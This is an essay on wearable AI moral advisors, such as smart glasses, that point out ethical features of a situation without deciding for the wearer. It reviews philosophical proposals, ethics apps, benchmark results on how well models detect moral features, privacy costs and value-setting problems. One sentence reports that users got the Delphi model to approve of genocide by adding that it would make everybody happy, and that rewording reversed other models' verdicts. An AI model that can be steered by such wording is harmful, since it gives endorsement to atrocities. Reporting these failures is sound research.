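# Wearable Aids to Moral Reasoning: Pointing Out Ethical Considerations Without Deciding for the Wearer

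## What the device does and what it leaves to the wearer

A wearable aid to moral reasoning is a device that detects morally relevant facts about its wearer's situation, points them out and explains them, and leaves the wearer to decide what to do. It could be a pair of smart glasses or an earpiece linked to a phone. It is one kind of artificial moral advisor, an AI system meant to help a person with moral decisions. Nobody appears to have built a complete device, but researchers have built some parts, and philosophers and computer scientists have described others in some detail.

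Moral features are facts about a situation that count morally for or against an action, such as a promise the action would break or a person it would leave at risk. A flag is a message that points out a moral feature without saying what to do, while a recommendation is a message that says which action to take. A device that only gives flags is meant to help the wearer see the situation better, on the assumption that a person who does will usually decide better.

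Suppose a team leader is wearing smart glasses on a video call. One of her team is away for medical treatment. He told her this in confidence last week, and she promised to keep it to herself. Somebody asks why he is missing from the schedule, and she is about to give the reason. His privacy and her promise both count against giving it, and the promise would bind her even if he cared little about privacy. But the team has to divide up his work and wants to know how long he will be gone, which counts in favour of telling them something. She would probably list all of this if a friend asked her about it that evening, but during the call she may think only of the question she was asked.

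### Five levels of help

A device could help the wearer by alerting her that something morally relevant is at stake, describing the moral features of the situation, asking her about them, recommending an action, or taking action itself.

| Level of help | What happens during the call | What remains for her to do |
|---|---|---|
| Draw attention | The glasses vibrate once as she begins to answer. | Work out what the signal refers to, weigh it, choose |
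| Describe | The lens displays: "He told you this in confidence and you promised to keep it private. The team needs to plan around his absence." | Weigh the features, choose |
| Ask | The lens displays: "What does the team need to know in order to plan?" | Find an answer, weigh it, choose |
| Recommend | The lens displays: "Tell them when he will be back and leave out the reason." | Accept or refuse |
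| Act | The device mutes her microphone and posts his dates of absence to the team's calendar. | Undo it, if she notices in time |

The wearer has the least to work out in the last two rows, but the amount does not fall steadily from row to row, because a question leaves her more to work out than a description does. It falls most between asking and recommending, where she goes from weighing several considerations to accepting or refusing a single answer. The question in the table also steers her away from giving the reason, although it does not tell her to keep quiet, so it is less neutral than it looks.

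Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished four kinds of function a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The model is not about ethics, but it applies well enough to the glasses. They acquire information through a microphone, a calendar and stored messages, and analyse it when software connects the sentence the wearer has begun with the promise she made last week. Recommending what to do would be part of selecting a decision, and muting her microphone would be part of carrying it out. A device that only flags is therefore highly automatic in acquiring and analysing information and leaves the other two stages to its wearer.

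The table does not show that even a single vibration, seemingly the most modest form of help, requires nearly as much acquisition and analysis as a full description. To vibrate at the right moment, the device must already have recorded the conversation, retrieved the promise and connected the two, so it may listen to everything while telling the wearer very little. She gets less of the result than she would from a full description, so she has less to check.

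Parasuraman and colleagues also stress that automation changes people's work rather than merely replacing it. A flag gives the team leader the new task of reading a message while her colleagues wait for an answer. Parasuraman and colleagues propose judging a degree of automation first by how it affects human performance, and only then by factors such as the machine's reliability and the severity of bad outcomes. Human performance is harder to judge here than in most control rooms, because people who agree on all the facts of the call may still disagree about whether she handled it well.

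### Noticing as one part of moral behaviour

The American psychologist James Rest divided moral behaviour into four components. The first is moral sensitivity, which Jordan (2007), in *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action*, explains as awareness of how one's actions affect others and of the responses available. The others are moral judgment, working out which response is right; moral motivation, putting that response ahead of other things one wants; and moral character, the strength to follow through. The team leader could fail at any of these. She might never think of the promise. She might think of it but wrongly conclude that the team's needs override it. She might reach the right conclusion but still prefer to get an awkward moment over with, or start out firm and give way when somebody presses her. A flag helps mainly with the first failure. It may also help with the others, since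 a timely reminder can strengthen a weak resolve, but it does not weigh the promise against the team's needs for her or make her care about keeping it.

People do seem to miss many ethical considerations. Jordan describes a study by Lind and colleagues in which viewers watched a television story about a hit-and-run accident and then discussed it in an open-ended interview. They mentioned about half of the story's 10 general characteristics, but on average only 3.63 of the 11 ethical issues that its reporting raised and 1.74 of the 6 parties affected by those issues. These figures probably overstate how much people miss, since a viewer may notice an issue and not mention it, and someone watching the news has no decision to make. A study of counselling supervision by Erwin comes closer to the team leader's position. Each case contained a clear moral issue (a counsellor had a second relationship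 with a client) and an ambiguous one (a breach of confidentiality), and respondents were more sensitive to the clear issue. Neither study involved a device, but they offer some evidence that people miss issues a device could flag.

It is less certain that filling this gap would lead to better decisions, because noticing ethical issues and judging them are only moderately correlated. Among first-year dental students, scores on a test of noticing ethical issues in a consultation correlated at 0.51 with scores on a standard test of moral judgment. Among third-year students, the correlation was 0.24 and not statistically significant. Rest's components also do not follow a fixed order. A person may decide first and only then consider what the decision affects, in which case a flag comes after the judgment it was meant to inform.

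Researchers also disagree about what noticing includes. Rest thought that moral thinking always involves some feeling, and many who followed him count an emotional response as part of moral sensitivity, while others count only recognition. Jordan opens her review with a recall coordinator at Ford in the 1970s, who examined evidence about the Pinto, a small car whose petrol tank ruptured in rear collisions. The evidence included photographs of a burnt-out car in which several people had died, and he voted against a recall. He later wrote that the concern for human life which used to wake him at night had become "a fairly removed, dispassionate process". Jordan treats this as a failure to recognise what was at stake. But he already had the facts, and if he lacked the feeling, a line of text repeating the number of deaths would have done little to supply it.

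The usual explanations of why people overlook moral features are haste, bias and missing information. Haste matters because people can attend to only a few things at once. Tassella, Chaput and Guillermin (2023), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, cite research on the limits of working memory and argue that if moral judgment is a kind of information processing, it must have the same limits. Someone under pressure can know everything relevant and fail to bring it to mind, as the team leader does with her promise. The paper's example of missing information is a person who switches on a washing machine without knowing that the power grid is under strain, so that the extra load may require a coal-fired plant to start up. The person can't tell from home that comfort and pollution are in conflict, but an advisor with a data link to the energy provider could reveal it.

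Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, mention favouritism towards oneself and one's own group as a frequent source of immoral behaviour. Favouritism can stop a person from noticing a moral feature, but it can also lead them to give too little weight to one they have noticed, and then a flag repeats what they already know. Lara and Deckers also propose that a system warn its user of conditions that impair deliberation, including lack of sleep, hunger, exhaustion, heat and noise. A worn device could measure several of these more easily than it could detect a broken promise. Such a warning is not a flag, however, because it concerns the wearer's state rather than a moral feature of the situation.

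### From ethics apps to artificial moral advisors

Software that prompts people to think about ethics is older than the smartphone. Lara and Deckers describe several teaching programs, including one based on the real case of Dax Cowart, a severely burned man who insisted on his right to stop treatment. The program played interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer and his mother, periodically prompted the student to decide whether to grant his request, and then presented material that might change the student's mind. It taught students to deliberate about a case that someone else had already identified as a moral problem.

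By the early 2010s, people were pursuing the same aim with phone apps. In July 2012 the philosopher Evan Selinger and the sustainability scientist Thomas Seager published "Digital Jiminy Crickets" in the online magazine *Slate*, named after the cricket who serves as Pinocchio's conscience in the Disney film. They asked whether apps that promote ethical behaviour diminish their users' own ability to make just decisions. *Are smart phone apps influencing our humanity?* (2012), a notice of the article from the Fulton Schools of Engineering, describes the benefits of such apps as evident and the drawbacks as elusive. An extract in Experientia's *Ethical decision-making apps damage our ability to make moral choices* concerns "promptware", software that cues good behaviour. Michael Schrage, a research fellow at MIT, had suggested that it might detect a user's exhaustion and recommend a pause before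 an important call. Such software resembles a wearable advisor because it monitors its user and gives unprompted messages, but it recommends an action rather than only pointing out a consideration.

The best-documented app of the period, Ethical Decision Making, worked differently. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University released it in April 2014, and Kolowich (2014) described it a month later in *But Is That Ethical?* The user lists everyone with a stake in a decision, rates one option by five criteria (utility, rights, justice, virtue and the common good), and gives each criterion a weight. The app then scores how ethical the option is from 1 to 100, according to the values supplied. One critic on Twitter called it "hilariously oversimplistic" for people with an education in ethics. The center's assistant director answered, in effect, that it was meant to make busy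 people deliberate in a slightly more organised way. The app had 1,580 downloads in its first month, and the center did not know how many users had consulted it about an actual decision.

Most of the app consists of questions, but its score out of 100 is close to a recommendation. Changing the scoring would also not remove another limitation, which is that a person who opens an ethics app has already noticed that there is something to think about. The team leader, halfway through her sentence, would never have opened it. The case for a wearable device rests largely on people in her position, who have not noticed the ethical question.

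Philosophers began developing fuller proposals in about 2015. Lara and Deckers sort them into three classes. In exhaustive enhancement, a machine makes the moral decisions, and people follow them because they face sanctions if they deviate or, in the extreme version, because a brain implant directs their actions. Auxiliary enhancement starts from the user's own values. In proposals by Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen and by Alberto Giubilini and Savulescu, as Lara and Deckers summarise them, the user ranks values or chooses a system that embodies them, and the machine recommends what accords with them. Lara and Deckers object that the user can then only accept or reject a result, without having to understand how it follows from the values. Their own proposal, Socratic enhancement, is a special kind of auxiliary aid, an assistant that questions the user's reasons instead of supplying a verdict.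 In *Can AI help us be better people?*, a Nautilus interview from after the release of ChatGPT, the philosopher Jon Rueda, who has defended the idea, said that nobody had yet developed it commercially, though some companies had approached Lara.

In terms of the five levels, an exhaustive system acts or issues orders, the value-based advisors recommend, and the Socratic assistant asks. None of the classes is defined by drawing attention or describing, though Lara and Deckers do have their assistant issue some warnings. Tassella and colleagues come closer to a device that draws attention. They divide an advisor's work among a "Moral Observer", which warns that an intended action has consequences that conflict with values the user has set beforehand, a "Moral Organizer", which lays out the conflict and the available options, and a "Moral Expert", which suggests how to settle it. A device with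 only the observer and the organizer would not recommend anything. Their washing machine is an easy case for an observer, however, because an energy provider can transmit the load on a power grid as a figure. No such figure exists for a promise that someone is about to break, so a device on the team leader's face would have to infer it from what people say and do.

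## How the device recognises a moral feature in a situation

To flag the team leader's promise, the glasses have to turn sound and images into a statement about what she owes her colleague. This takes four steps: sensing the situation, describing it, listing candidate moral features, and checking which ones the wearer may have missed. One AI model might carry out several steps together, but separating them helps show where a flag can go wrong.

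### From sound and images to a flag

| Step | What it should yield during the call | A possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | The question about the schedule, the start of her answer, and a record of last week's conversation | She is wearing headphones, so the glasses pick up her voice but not the question |
| Describe | "She is about to explain a colleague's absence. He told her the reason in confidence and she promised to keep it private." | The description reverses the roles and has him promising her |
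| List moral features | His privacy, her promise, the team's need to plan | The list omits the team's need, so the flag is one-sided |
| Check what she may have missed | The promise, because nothing she has said refers to it | She remembers the promise and was only going to say when he will be back |

The camera contributes little here because everything that matters is in what people said. It would matter more if the wearer were walking past someone who had collapsed. Body sensors, such as those in a watch, mainly track the wearer's own state, and a raised pulse could come from an awkward question or from climbing stairs. The most important input in her case is the record of an earlier conversation, which no sensor can supply if she didn't have the glasses with her when she made the promise.

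The later steps cannot recover what the description leaves out. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discerning What Matters* that writing an ordinary test case takes a good deal of moral judgment. The writer keeps the details that plainly matter, leaves out the weather and the furniture, and uses verbs such as "steal" or "lie" that already imply a verdict. Nobody selects and labels the details of a wearer's day in this way. If the software writes "she answers a question about the schedule", it omits the promise. If it writes "she betrays a confidence", it has judged her answer before anyone weighs the team's needs.

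Somebody has to choose the values that determine the list of candidates. The final check is also hard, because the device has no access to the wearer's thoughts. It could go by what she has said, but people often have things in mind without mentioning them. A flag about something she already remembers would be a false alarm and would distract her at a bad moment.

Even low error rates add up over four steps. If each step succeeded 90% of the time and the errors were independent, all four would succeed only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

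### What smart glasses can sense and process

Most of the sensing hardware already exists. On 12 November 2026 Google opened pre-orders for glasses that run its Gemini assistant. Izadi (2026), in *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair*, describes them as offering hands-free help and having a 12-megapixel camera. Samsung built the hardware, which has four microphones, open-ear speakers, no display and a battery that lasts up to nine hours, according to International Business Times Australia's *Google and Samsung Open Preorders for Gemini Smart Glasses From $395*. General sale begins on 10 December in the United States and South Korea. Meta's glasses are broadly similar and have been available for longer. Ray-Ban's Meta models made up 81.3% of AI glasses shipments in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research group Omdia in CNA's *Warby Parker bets on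 Google AI glasses for growth* (2026).

ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Gemini-Powered Smartglasses With Strict Privacy Features To Stop Misuse* (2026) describes how the wearer of Google's glasses taps the frame or says "Hey Gemini" to ask about a mural, get directions or have speech translated. The Guided Vision function gives spoken descriptions to people who are blind or have low vision, which is similar to the describing step in the table. Gemini can also take notes, which might include a record of a promise. But none of the announced functions points out moral features, and no wearable that does so appears to be on sale.

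Turning these glasses into such a device would take more than a new app. Their assistant mostly responds to requests, whereas a moral advisor would have to sense continuously, and the quoted battery life is probably not based on continuous use. Because the glasses have no display, the advisor would have to speak into the team leader's ear while her colleagues were talking. Google's glasses also redact bystanders' faces before Gemini processes the images. This protects privacy but removes expressions of fear or distress, which are often the first sign that something is wrong.

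### Cues, verdicts and reasons

People usually notice that something is morally at stake without going through a list. In an example from Kilov and colleagues, passers-by who see an injured person in the street recognise at once that the injury matters, and disregard the day of the week and what the person is wearing. Philosophers disagree about how much of this is perception. Some hold that people can perceive wrongness itself, much as they see that a face is sad. But wrongness has no look or sound of its own. The team leader could say the same words on two calls and break a promise on only one of them.

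The philosophers Jonna Vance and Preston Werner have defended a more modest view, called attentional moral perception. They hold that a person's attention can be tuned to cues of moral difference, such as a flinch or a lowered voice. Her attention goes to the person who flinched and stays there, so she picks up the difference even though her experience doesn't represent the situation as wrong.

If this is right, a detector too need only respond to cues that tend to accompany moral features, such as the phrase "between you and me", without recognising wrongness. It can leave the judgment to the wearer, which suits a device that only flags. A cue alone is enough to trigger a vibration, but to explain the flag the device must also identify what the cue was a sign of. Many moral features, including the team leader's promise, also have no cue at the moment of decision. A detector that learned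 from where people direct their attention would also miss what they tend to miss. If people attend less to the distress of strangers, for example, the detector would be less likely to flag it.

An earlier line of research produced moral verdicts without first identifying the features of a situation. In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments. Given a short description of an action, Delphi returned a brief judgment, such as that the action was rude or acceptable. Users soon got it to approve of genocide by adding that this would make everybody happy. Kilov and colleagues grant that systems like Delphi predict common moral intuitions well, but compare them to a program that predicts how people answer arithmetic questions and so reproduces their mistakes. They also cite work by Albrecht and colleagues, who reversed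 language models' ethical verdicts by rewording cases without changing their moral content.

The more basic problem for a wearable is that a promise can affect the verdict on "telling the team why a colleague is away" only if somebody includes it in the description. A successor, ClarifyDelphi, partly addressed this by generating questions whose answers could change the verdict. Researchers have since turned mostly to general-purpose large language models, the kind behind chatbots, and to tests of these models' reasoning as well as their verdicts.

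### Finding moral features in written cases

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is one such test, built from 1,000 written dilemmas averaging 195 words. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 20 to 49 criteria for good reasoning about each dilemma, 23,018 in all. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something that would badly damage an answer, to +3, for something essential. About 39% of the criteria concern identifying the relevant considerations, and the rest concern clarity, handling conflicts between considerations, helpfulness and avoiding harm. A language model marks which criteria a piece of reasoning satisfies, and the score is the weight of those criteria relative to the total.

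The criteria do not favour a particular verdict. To test this, Chiu and colleagues had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The arguments for each side averaged 0.53 and 0.55, which is not a significant difference. A device that points out considerations without recommending a decision needs a test that scores the reasoning rather than the verdict, because a model could reach a sensible verdict while overlooking half the reasons.

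On average, the 14 models tested satisfied 52.7% of the criteria for identifying considerations. Scores ranged from 32.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 69.1% for the larger of two Qwen3 models, with GPT-5 at 55.9%. In a dilemma about using AI for mental health assistance, Gemini 2.5 Flash did not mention the patients. The models scored much higher, 81.1%, on avoiding harmful advice, so harmless advice is poor evidence that a model has identified every consideration that matters.

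These scores come from the models' intermediate reasoning, and for commercial models Chiu and colleagues mostly had only summaries. The summaries may have left out some considerations, which could explain part of Gemini's poor result. Longer reasoning also tends to satisfy more criteria, so a second version of the score corrects for length. Neither version suits a wearable, because a flag has room for only one or two considerations. A model that found half the considerations in a situation would still be useful if it reliably found the most important one, but an average score does not show whether it did.

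*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model gets from an abstract value to a judgment about a particular action. The model first derives a precept p from a value v in a situation q, written ψ(q, v) = p. It then evaluates whether each consequence of an action satisfies the precept (1) or contradicts it (0). In the team leader's case, loyalty might yield the precept "do not repeat what he told you in confidence", and telling the team the reason would contradict it.

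Their benchmark, AMAeval, has models both rate existing arguments of these two kinds and write new ones. Nearly every model was better at applying a precept than at deriving one. Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters had the highest overall score, 62.19. A classifier accepted 96.7% of the arguments in which it applied a precept, but only 70.1% of those in which it derived one. These figures are uncertain because the classifier matched human ratings in only about 75% of test cases. Galatolo and colleagues also tested only open models from 2024 and 2025, and left out those trained to reason at length. If the pattern holds, a device would be more likely to make mistakes in working out what loyalty requires on this particular call than in noticing that an answer breaks a rule it already has. Galatolo and colleagues assume that a model can identify the possible actions and their consequences, which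 AMAeval does not test.

A wearable would also have to find the moral features among much irrelevant material. Kilov and colleagues tested this in 2025 by comparing six language models with people. On 12 published test cases, raters judged four of the models better than laypeople at identifying moral features, and none worse. The researchers then wrote 12 new cases without morally loaded language and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant detail. On these, none of the models did significantly better than laypeople, and three did significantly worse. The largest gap was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a coefficient of −0.35 relative to the lay answers. In the researchers' statistical model, this means raters would prefer Claude's answer in about 41 of 100 comparisons (1/(1 + e^0.35) ≈ 0.41). The gap is modest, and the lay answers had an advantage because the researchers had picked the best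 of several for each case. Professional philosophers did no better than laypeople.

Newer models may cope better with noise. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, had eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, list the moral features of 1,000 short cases, then repeat the task with emotional stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories added. On a measure of similarity in meaning, a model's lists for the clean and noisy versions of the same case scored between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with an average of about 0.61 for its lists for two unrelated cases. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what they were about.

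This is encouraging for a device that has to pick out a promise from a day of conversation, but the test measures stability, not correctness. The researchers acknowledge that a model would pass if it produced the same generic list for every version of a case. The cases were also easier in one respect than those of 2025, because the researchers selected them with a dictionary of moral language and favoured the clearest examples, whereas the earlier experiment had removed such language. People at work seldom use explicit moral language when they are about to betray a confidence.

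*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a further reason for caution about such results. Moral competence in a strong sense includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and by that standard current models have no moral competence, however well they score. A device that only flags moral considerations does not need these qualities, since the wearer supplies the concern. But it does need reliable output, and the paper counts the failures researchers have observed as evidence against robust competence.

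### Finding them from the wearer's point of view

Tests on first-person video come closer to what a worn device would see. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 questions about 1,077 clips of people interacting, filmed from one participant's point of view. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the norm of helping conflicts with the norm of keeping a safe distance. The model chooses the most appropriate of five actions and then the best justification for it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. Many of the norms concern politeness or personal space, so the test covers more than morality. All the annotators were from the United States.

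Rezaei and colleagues also gave some models a detailed written description in place of the video. GPT-4o's score fell from 39.8% to 21.0%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 45.3% to 30.7%. One model wrote all the descriptions, and better ones might narrow the gap, but the drop suggests that a device loses useful information when it converts a scene into words before looking for moral features.

Rezaei and colleagues examined the models' reasoning on 100 of the tasks and attributed more than 70% of the errors to reasoning about norms and fewer than 25% to perception. In the table's terms, most errors would come from listing and weighing the features rather than from describing the scene.

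Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *EgoGapBench*, found a weakness that falls between the two. They showed models photographs of several people and asked what the person at the camera's position should do next. In a baseball scene photographed from behind home plate, where the umpire stands, one model chose to get ready to hit the ball, which is the batter's job. The best model, GPT-5.4, got 66.1% correct, while the one person who took the test got 94.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% when the right response was passive, such as watching or waiting, but only 50.9% when it was active. The task was harder because the photographs lacked the hands and other bodily cues that footage from glasses often includes. Newer models may also do better.

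A device that confuses the wearer with someone else could describe a real obligation accurately but flag it to the wrong person. For a moral advisor, this mistake would be serious even if the device recognised everything else in the scene. A promise binds the person who made it, and a duty to help may fall on the nurse in the room and not on the visitor.

Video and photographs would not have helped much with the team leader's call, which depends on speech and on a conversation from the week before. EgoNormia has no audio, and its clips do not span several days. None of these tests, in text or images, measures how well a model can judge which features a particular person has missed. This final check is what would make a flag useful to the wearer, but it remains essentially untested.

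### The cost to people nearby

A device that watches for moral features has to record other people, most of whom will not know its purpose. Makers of smart glasses offer some protection. ETV Bharat reports that Google's glasses stop recording if someone covers the indicator light, and that Google does not use the camera's images to train AI models. But the light signals photo and video capture, and a moral advisor would often depend on sound. Google also keeps the text of Gemini conversations for 18 months by default, according to International Business Times Australia.

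CNA reports that one of Britain's biggest pub chains has limited the use of such glasses, that Norway's government plans to ban them temporarily in certain locations, and that Australia is considering keeping camera-equipped glasses out of government workplaces. A moral advisor would fall under the same rules whatever its purpose, and it would probably collect more data than ordinary camera glasses do, since it could not wait for the wearer to ask a question.

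In the team leader's case, the colleague whom the flag is supposed to protect loses privacy. The glasses can remind her of the promise only if they have kept some record of him telling her about his medical treatment. He did not choose to tell a technology company, and if he had known about the recording, he might have said nothing, or felt that she was breaking her promise by wearing the glasses. The device could store only a note that the reason for his absence is confidential, which would be enough for this flag. But the software would still have to process the whole conversation to write that note, and it would have to predict at the time which parts might matter later.

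## Whose values determine what is pointed out

The team leader's call could have many moral features besides the promise, her colleague's privacy and the team's need to plan. These might include fairness to whoever takes over his work, and the trust of the others, who may wonder what she repeats about them. A lens has room for only one or two features, so the device needs a rule for which ones are worth mentioning, and any such rule reflects somebody's values.

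The philosopher Roderick Firth avoided this problem in 1952 by imagining an "ideal observer" who knows every non-moral fact and can picture all the facts at once. This observer is also disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal human being. On Firth's theory, to call an act right is to say that this observer would react to it in a certain way, for example with approval. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence*, explain that Firth gave his observer all the facts, not only the morally relevant ones, because he was trying to define morality and a test of moral relevance would have assumed that definition. A practical advisor has to select which facts to point out, and its standard for selecting them could come from what the wearer says she values, her past behaviour, several moral traditions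 or the maker.

### The wearer's stated values

In *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, Savulescu and Maslen (2015) proposed a system with two different functions. It would alert people to features of their body, mind or surroundings that might impair their moral judgment, and advise them on what to do based on their own values.

One of their examples of the first job is a warning to someone who has slept badly and has high testosterone. Both conditions make people more likely to favour the greatest overall benefit, so the person's present view may not match their more lasting principles. The warning is based on the assumption that the rested judgment is better, although it looks like a plain medical fact. Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, objects that overall benefit may sometimes be the right standard, in which case the warning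 would do harm.

For the second job, the user goes through a list of values and gives each a weight between 0 and 1. Klincewicz quotes the list, which has nine entries, among them helping others, legality, environmental protection and keeping promises. The system then estimates how far each available action would uphold a value (up to 1) or compromise it (down to −1), and adjusts the estimate by the weight. If it simply adds up the results, the score of an action *a* is the sum of *wᵢsᵢ(a)*, where *wᵢ* is the weight of value *i* and *sᵢ(a)* is the estimate for that value. With invented figures, the team leader's call might look like this:

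| Value and weight | Give the reason | Say only when he will be back | Say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping promises (1) | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Autonomy of others (0.6) | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Helping others (0.5) | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Weighted total | −1.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Savulescu and Maslen's system would recommend the middle option. A device that only flags considerations could leave out the totals and show the values that her intended answer affects most. But if it had room for only two, it would show the promise (−1) and his autonomy (−0.6), which both count against giving the reason, and drop the team's need for help (+0.5). A rule that always showed something from each side would prevent this, but the designer would have chosen that rule, not her. What she is shown also depends on the list of values, which has no entry for privacy or honesty, so his privacy has to be counted under autonomy. Savulescu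 and Maslen do not claim that the list is complete, but a user who works through it will probably think mostly about what is on it.

Giubilini and Savulescu model their advisor on Firth's observer. It is disinterested (unless its user instructs it otherwise), dispassionate and consistent, but the user's principles determine which facts are relevant. Its advice therefore takes the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this." Two people on the same call could receive different information because their advisors would look for different things. If the team leader had chosen strictly utilitarian principles, the advisor would mention only the promise's effects, perhaps by saying "He may stop confiding in you."

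Few people could write down their principles, so the advisor would ask what they think is right in various situations and work out rules from the answers. People close to each other could also share their settings, so that someone booking a restaurant is reminded that their partner is vegetarian. Similarly, the team leader's glasses could take account of her colleague's wish for privacy even if he had never asked for a promise. The advisor mainly recommends, but Giubilini and Savulescu also want it to take over a function of emotions, drawing attention to morally relevant aspects of a situation before conscious reflection, much as a flag from the glasses would.

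### When the stated values are wrong or out of date

A device built on its wearer's values will repeat the wearer's errors. Klincewicz gives the example of John, a white American who grew up among racists and is prejudiced against Chinese people. John sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person and does not report it. Klincewicz grants that more information might change what John does if his bias is unconscious. But if John knows his reasons and stands by them, he will treat the victim's ethnicity as a reason to keep quiet. He may even give justice and benevolence full weight, because he cares about both but thinks that Chinese people do not count. The weights would not show this exclusion, since they measure only how much each value matters to him.

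Savulescu and Maslen answer that respecting many values does not mean accepting just any value, because common human morality requires some objective standards. This is reasonable, but it brings in a standard other than the user's. Klincewicz would go further and build a system that argues from moral theories such as Kantianism and utilitarianism and recommends what to do, answering yes or no when John asks whether to report the officer.

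Klincewicz also doubts that the device would help people with better values, because someone who already cares about gender bias hardly needs a prompt about it, and someone who doesn't care will ignore the prompt. This argument doesn't account for the team leader, who cares about her promise but hasn't thought of it. Volkman and Gabriels (2023) similarly reply in *AI Moral Enhancement* that the objection is important but overstated, because many people have decent values but are bad at acting on them.

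Giubilini and Savulescu hope an advisor might even improve its user's values. A committed utilitarian who is advised to give half their income to charity may decide to give a third instead, or conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding. Such mutual adjustment between principles and particular judgments aims at what philosophers call reflective equilibrium. However, *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) points out that people who keep hearing that they fall short may just lower their standards.

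Another objection is that people may not have settled values to enter. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors: A New Perspective from Moral Psychology*, argue that Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor assumes a stable set of principles that people do not have. They draw on research describing two interacting processes behind judgments. One attaches a learned value directly to a kind of action, such as a trained dislike of gossip, while the other estimates what an action will lead to in the current situation. Their relative influence varies with experience, time, goals and the complexity of the task, so the same person can judge similar cases differently. The team leader therefore has no unbiased moment in which to enter her true weights. She might give promises a 1 on a quiet Sunday, then think during Tuesday's call that the team's needs matter more. Liu and colleagues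 regard this flexibility as useful in new situations, not as a defect that software should correct.

Values also change over longer periods, and sometimes suddenly. Liu and colleagues give the example of watching the video of George Floyd's murder. People can update their settings, but they may not notice that their values have changed until after they have made decisions based on outdated advice.

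These points count less against a device that flags considerations than against one that recommends answers. To recommend an answer, the software has to settle the conflict between the promise and the team's needs, while a device that flags can mention both and leave her to rank them in the moment. But outdated settings are harder to notice with a device that flags. A strange recommendation would at least give her a reason to check her settings, whereas a value she weighted at zero three years ago would never come up.

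Savulescu and Maslen's system would automatically adjust the weights to fit what the user does, but if the team leader gave in and told her colleagues the reason, the system might lower the weight of promises and be less likely to remind her next time. Liu and colleagues add that a system that learns from which advice people accept could confirm whatever they already believe, since people tend to accept what suits their worldview.

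### Values inferred from the wearer's record

Giubilini and Savulescu have since accepted much of this criticism. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), they and three co-authors count the earlier advisor among the proposals that treat personal morality as static. Their alternative is iSAGE ("individualized System for Applied Guidance in Ethics"), a language model that would be trained further on material by or about one person. That person would choose the material, which could include reflections on ethical topics, social media posts, answers to questionnaires, conversations about dilemmas, and possibly speech recordings and data on behaviour. Connections to email, a calendar or a fitness tracker could keep the model up to date.

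A typical answer would be that someone who made the user's past choices puts certain values above others, and so would probably choose one option over another now. It would also include a confidence level and the evidence used, so that the user can disagree. On the call, the lens might display, "You have usually kept confidences, even when colleagues pressed you." This describes the team leader more than her situation, and refers to the promise only indirectly. Because the full answer also predicts what she would choose, it is close to a recommendation.

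The main difficulty is that a record of what people did may not show what they value. Giubilini and colleagues give the example of Alex, who cares about family but has a new job with long hours and frequent travel. By tracking her calendar and email, iSAGE could point out that she is visiting home less often, or it could report that career has overtaken family among her values. The same calendar entries could mean that she is failing to live up to her values or that her values have changed. Giubilini and colleagues reply that iSAGE would make the pattern explicit and leave Alex to say which it is. That is a good answer for a conversation at home, but software that has to choose a flag within seconds must already be relying on one of the two interpretations.

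There is some evidence that language models can do part of this. Giubilini and colleagues cite a study by Dong and colleagues in which models predicted users' preferences from their profiles and were right more than 80% of the time when their stated confidence was high. Giubilini and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested such predictions for moral guidance. They also mention the worry that a prediction might fulfil itself, because a person who keeps hearing that she puts her career first may begin to do so.

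Flags would be better based on a narrower part of the record, the wearer's past regrets. O'Neill and colleagues describe Flora, who is deciding whether to refuse the chicken her grandmother has cooked. An assistant could remind her to consider her grandmother's feelings, because she has regretted not doing so on similar occasions. Past regrets are a more direct guide than general values to what a person tends to overlook. If the team leader once apologised for repeating something private, the assistant would have a good reason to point out when information was shared in confidence. The method fails for mistakes the wearer never recognised, and John presumably has no regrets about the officer.

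Any of these profiles would be sensitive. A landlord might want to know whether an applicant respects property rights, and O'Neill and colleagues also imagine people checking on a fiancée's views about cheating or a babysitter's influence. Employers, divorce lawyers and the police would also be interested. People are less tolerant of moral disagreement than of other kinds, so someone whose profile leaked could lose friends or a job. Patterns across many users could even help someone make guesses about people who never used such a device. Giubilini and colleagues suggest informed consent and small models that run on the user's computer or phone. Local storage would make large leaks less likely, but it would not keep out a suspicious partner who knows the password. A list of five things to watch for would also reveal much less than a model trained on years of email.

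### Several traditions side by side

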